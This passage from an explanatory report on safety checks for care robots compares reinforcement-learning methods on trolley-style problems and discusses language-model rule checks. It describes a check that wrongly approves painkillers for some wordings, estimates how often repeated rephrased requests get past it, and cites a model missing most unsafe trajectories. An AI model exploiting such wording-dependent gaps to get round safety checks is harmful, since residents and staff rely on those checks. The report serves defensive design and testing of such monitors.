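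| Problem | PPO, task reward only | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PPO, penalty subtracted | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic lever problem | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 | 0.297 |
| Harder lever problem | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 | 0.051 |
| Push, pull a lever or sacrifice itself | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 | 0.955 |

The top norm is minimising harm to people in the first two rows and avoiding direct personal harm in the third. Subtracting the penalty worked best in every problem the researchers reported. A program that pursued only the task did worse than random moves in all three rows. In the third, random moves also beat CPO, probably because a robot moving at random rarely pushes anyone and the top norm accounts for nearly the whole score.

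The penalty influences what the system learns but doesn't block forbidden actions. The experiments didn't involve language models or physical robots. The simulator reports every harm exactly, whereas a care robot would have to detect harm itself. The ranking has to be strict, so it can't represent two duties of equal weight, as Rosen and colleagues acknowledge. The scoring method would still be useful for testing a robot with written rules, since a designer could run whole simulated errands with and without the rule check and compare the harm done.

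### How much verdicts vary and how long they take

The main advantage of a language model over hand-coded rules is that it covers cases nobody listed. For example, it applies a rule against harming living things to hands, cats and houseplants, whereas a programmer must define every term in the formulas of Arkin's governor.

The disadvantage is that the same rule can lead to different verdicts. One cause is wording, as in the two supermarket errors. Another is chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Bandara and colleagues warn that the same question can therefore get different answers on different runs. Their experiment can't separate the two causes, since they changed the wording every time. Separating them would require repeating each wording several times. With two errors in 40 runs, the true error rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 17%.

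Even a low error rate matters when people repeat a request. Suppose a check wrongly approves the painkillers for one wording in 20, and a resident in pain asks ten times in different words. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one request gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The robot could avoid this by storing its first refusal and sticking to it until something relevant changes, such as the next dose becoming due. That would also make the robot more predictable for the staff.

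Judging a whole sequence of movements seems harder for a language model than judging one instruction. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a 2025 study in which a language model missed nearly 83% of unsafe robot trajectories. This figure includes cases where the model identified the wrong step as unsafe, so it may have detected some danger in those trajectories.

The supermarket check added 0.65 seconds on average, which is acceptable before an errand begins. But the delay can be much longer when a large model also has to interpret the robot's surroundings. The survey reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 7.7 seconds per decision on the hardest routes of a simulated city that kept moving while the model processed each decision. A resident could walk about six metres in that time. Models that took longer to respond collided more often. In another test, where Astra controlled a robot's actions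 directly, each call took 18.56 seconds.

A designer can avoid much of the variation and delay by leaving the clearest rules, such as the medicine rule, in code, which gives the same answer however the resident phrases her request. The language model would then handle questions nobody thought to code for, such as whether tidying a shelf puts something dangerous within reach. It should be able to block an action the coded rules allow, but not approve one they forbid.

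The language model will still need retesting, because a software update can change how it applies a constitution even if the text stays the same. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends repeating safety tests on the robot in action after every model update. Otherwise, a nurse who has learned what the robot will refuse may find that it refuses something different after an update.
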